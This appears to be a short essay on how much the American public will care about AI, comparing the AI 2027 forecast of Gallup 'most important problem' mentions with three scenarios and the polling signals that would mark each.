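*AI 2027* forecasts that 4% of Americans will name AI in 2027 when Gallup asks them for the country's most important problem. This is one of the few published forecasts of how much the public will care about AI. In September 2026, 4% would have put AI level with fuel prices and racism, far behind the government and inflation. The forecast is strikingly low for a year in which *AI 2027* imagines superhuman AI.

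If AI causes no deadly accident and unemployment stays low, data centres and other present harms will probably keep AI in politics while extinction gets less attention. This seems the most likely course, since it needs nothing new to happen. It would show up in polls if AP-NORC's 35% held or rose while fewer people named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory most recently put that second share at 34%, and a fall below 24% would take it back to where it was before the September wave.

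If AI indisputably destroys many jobs or kills people, its salience could rise within months. If the rise lasted, AI would get its own line in Gallup's table and stay at 5% or more for at least half a year. A single high month wouldn't be enough, because mentions of the war fell quickly. To show that people were voting on catastrophic risk, the answers would also need to mention loss of control or extinction.

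If Congress passes a law and new models do little visible harm, attention to both kinds of risk could fade, even if the danger is still growing. Fear of nuclear war faded after the test ban treaty of 1963. If the same happened with AI, YouGov would find liberals becoming less worried as well, and newspapers would move stories about the new regulator from the front page to the business section.
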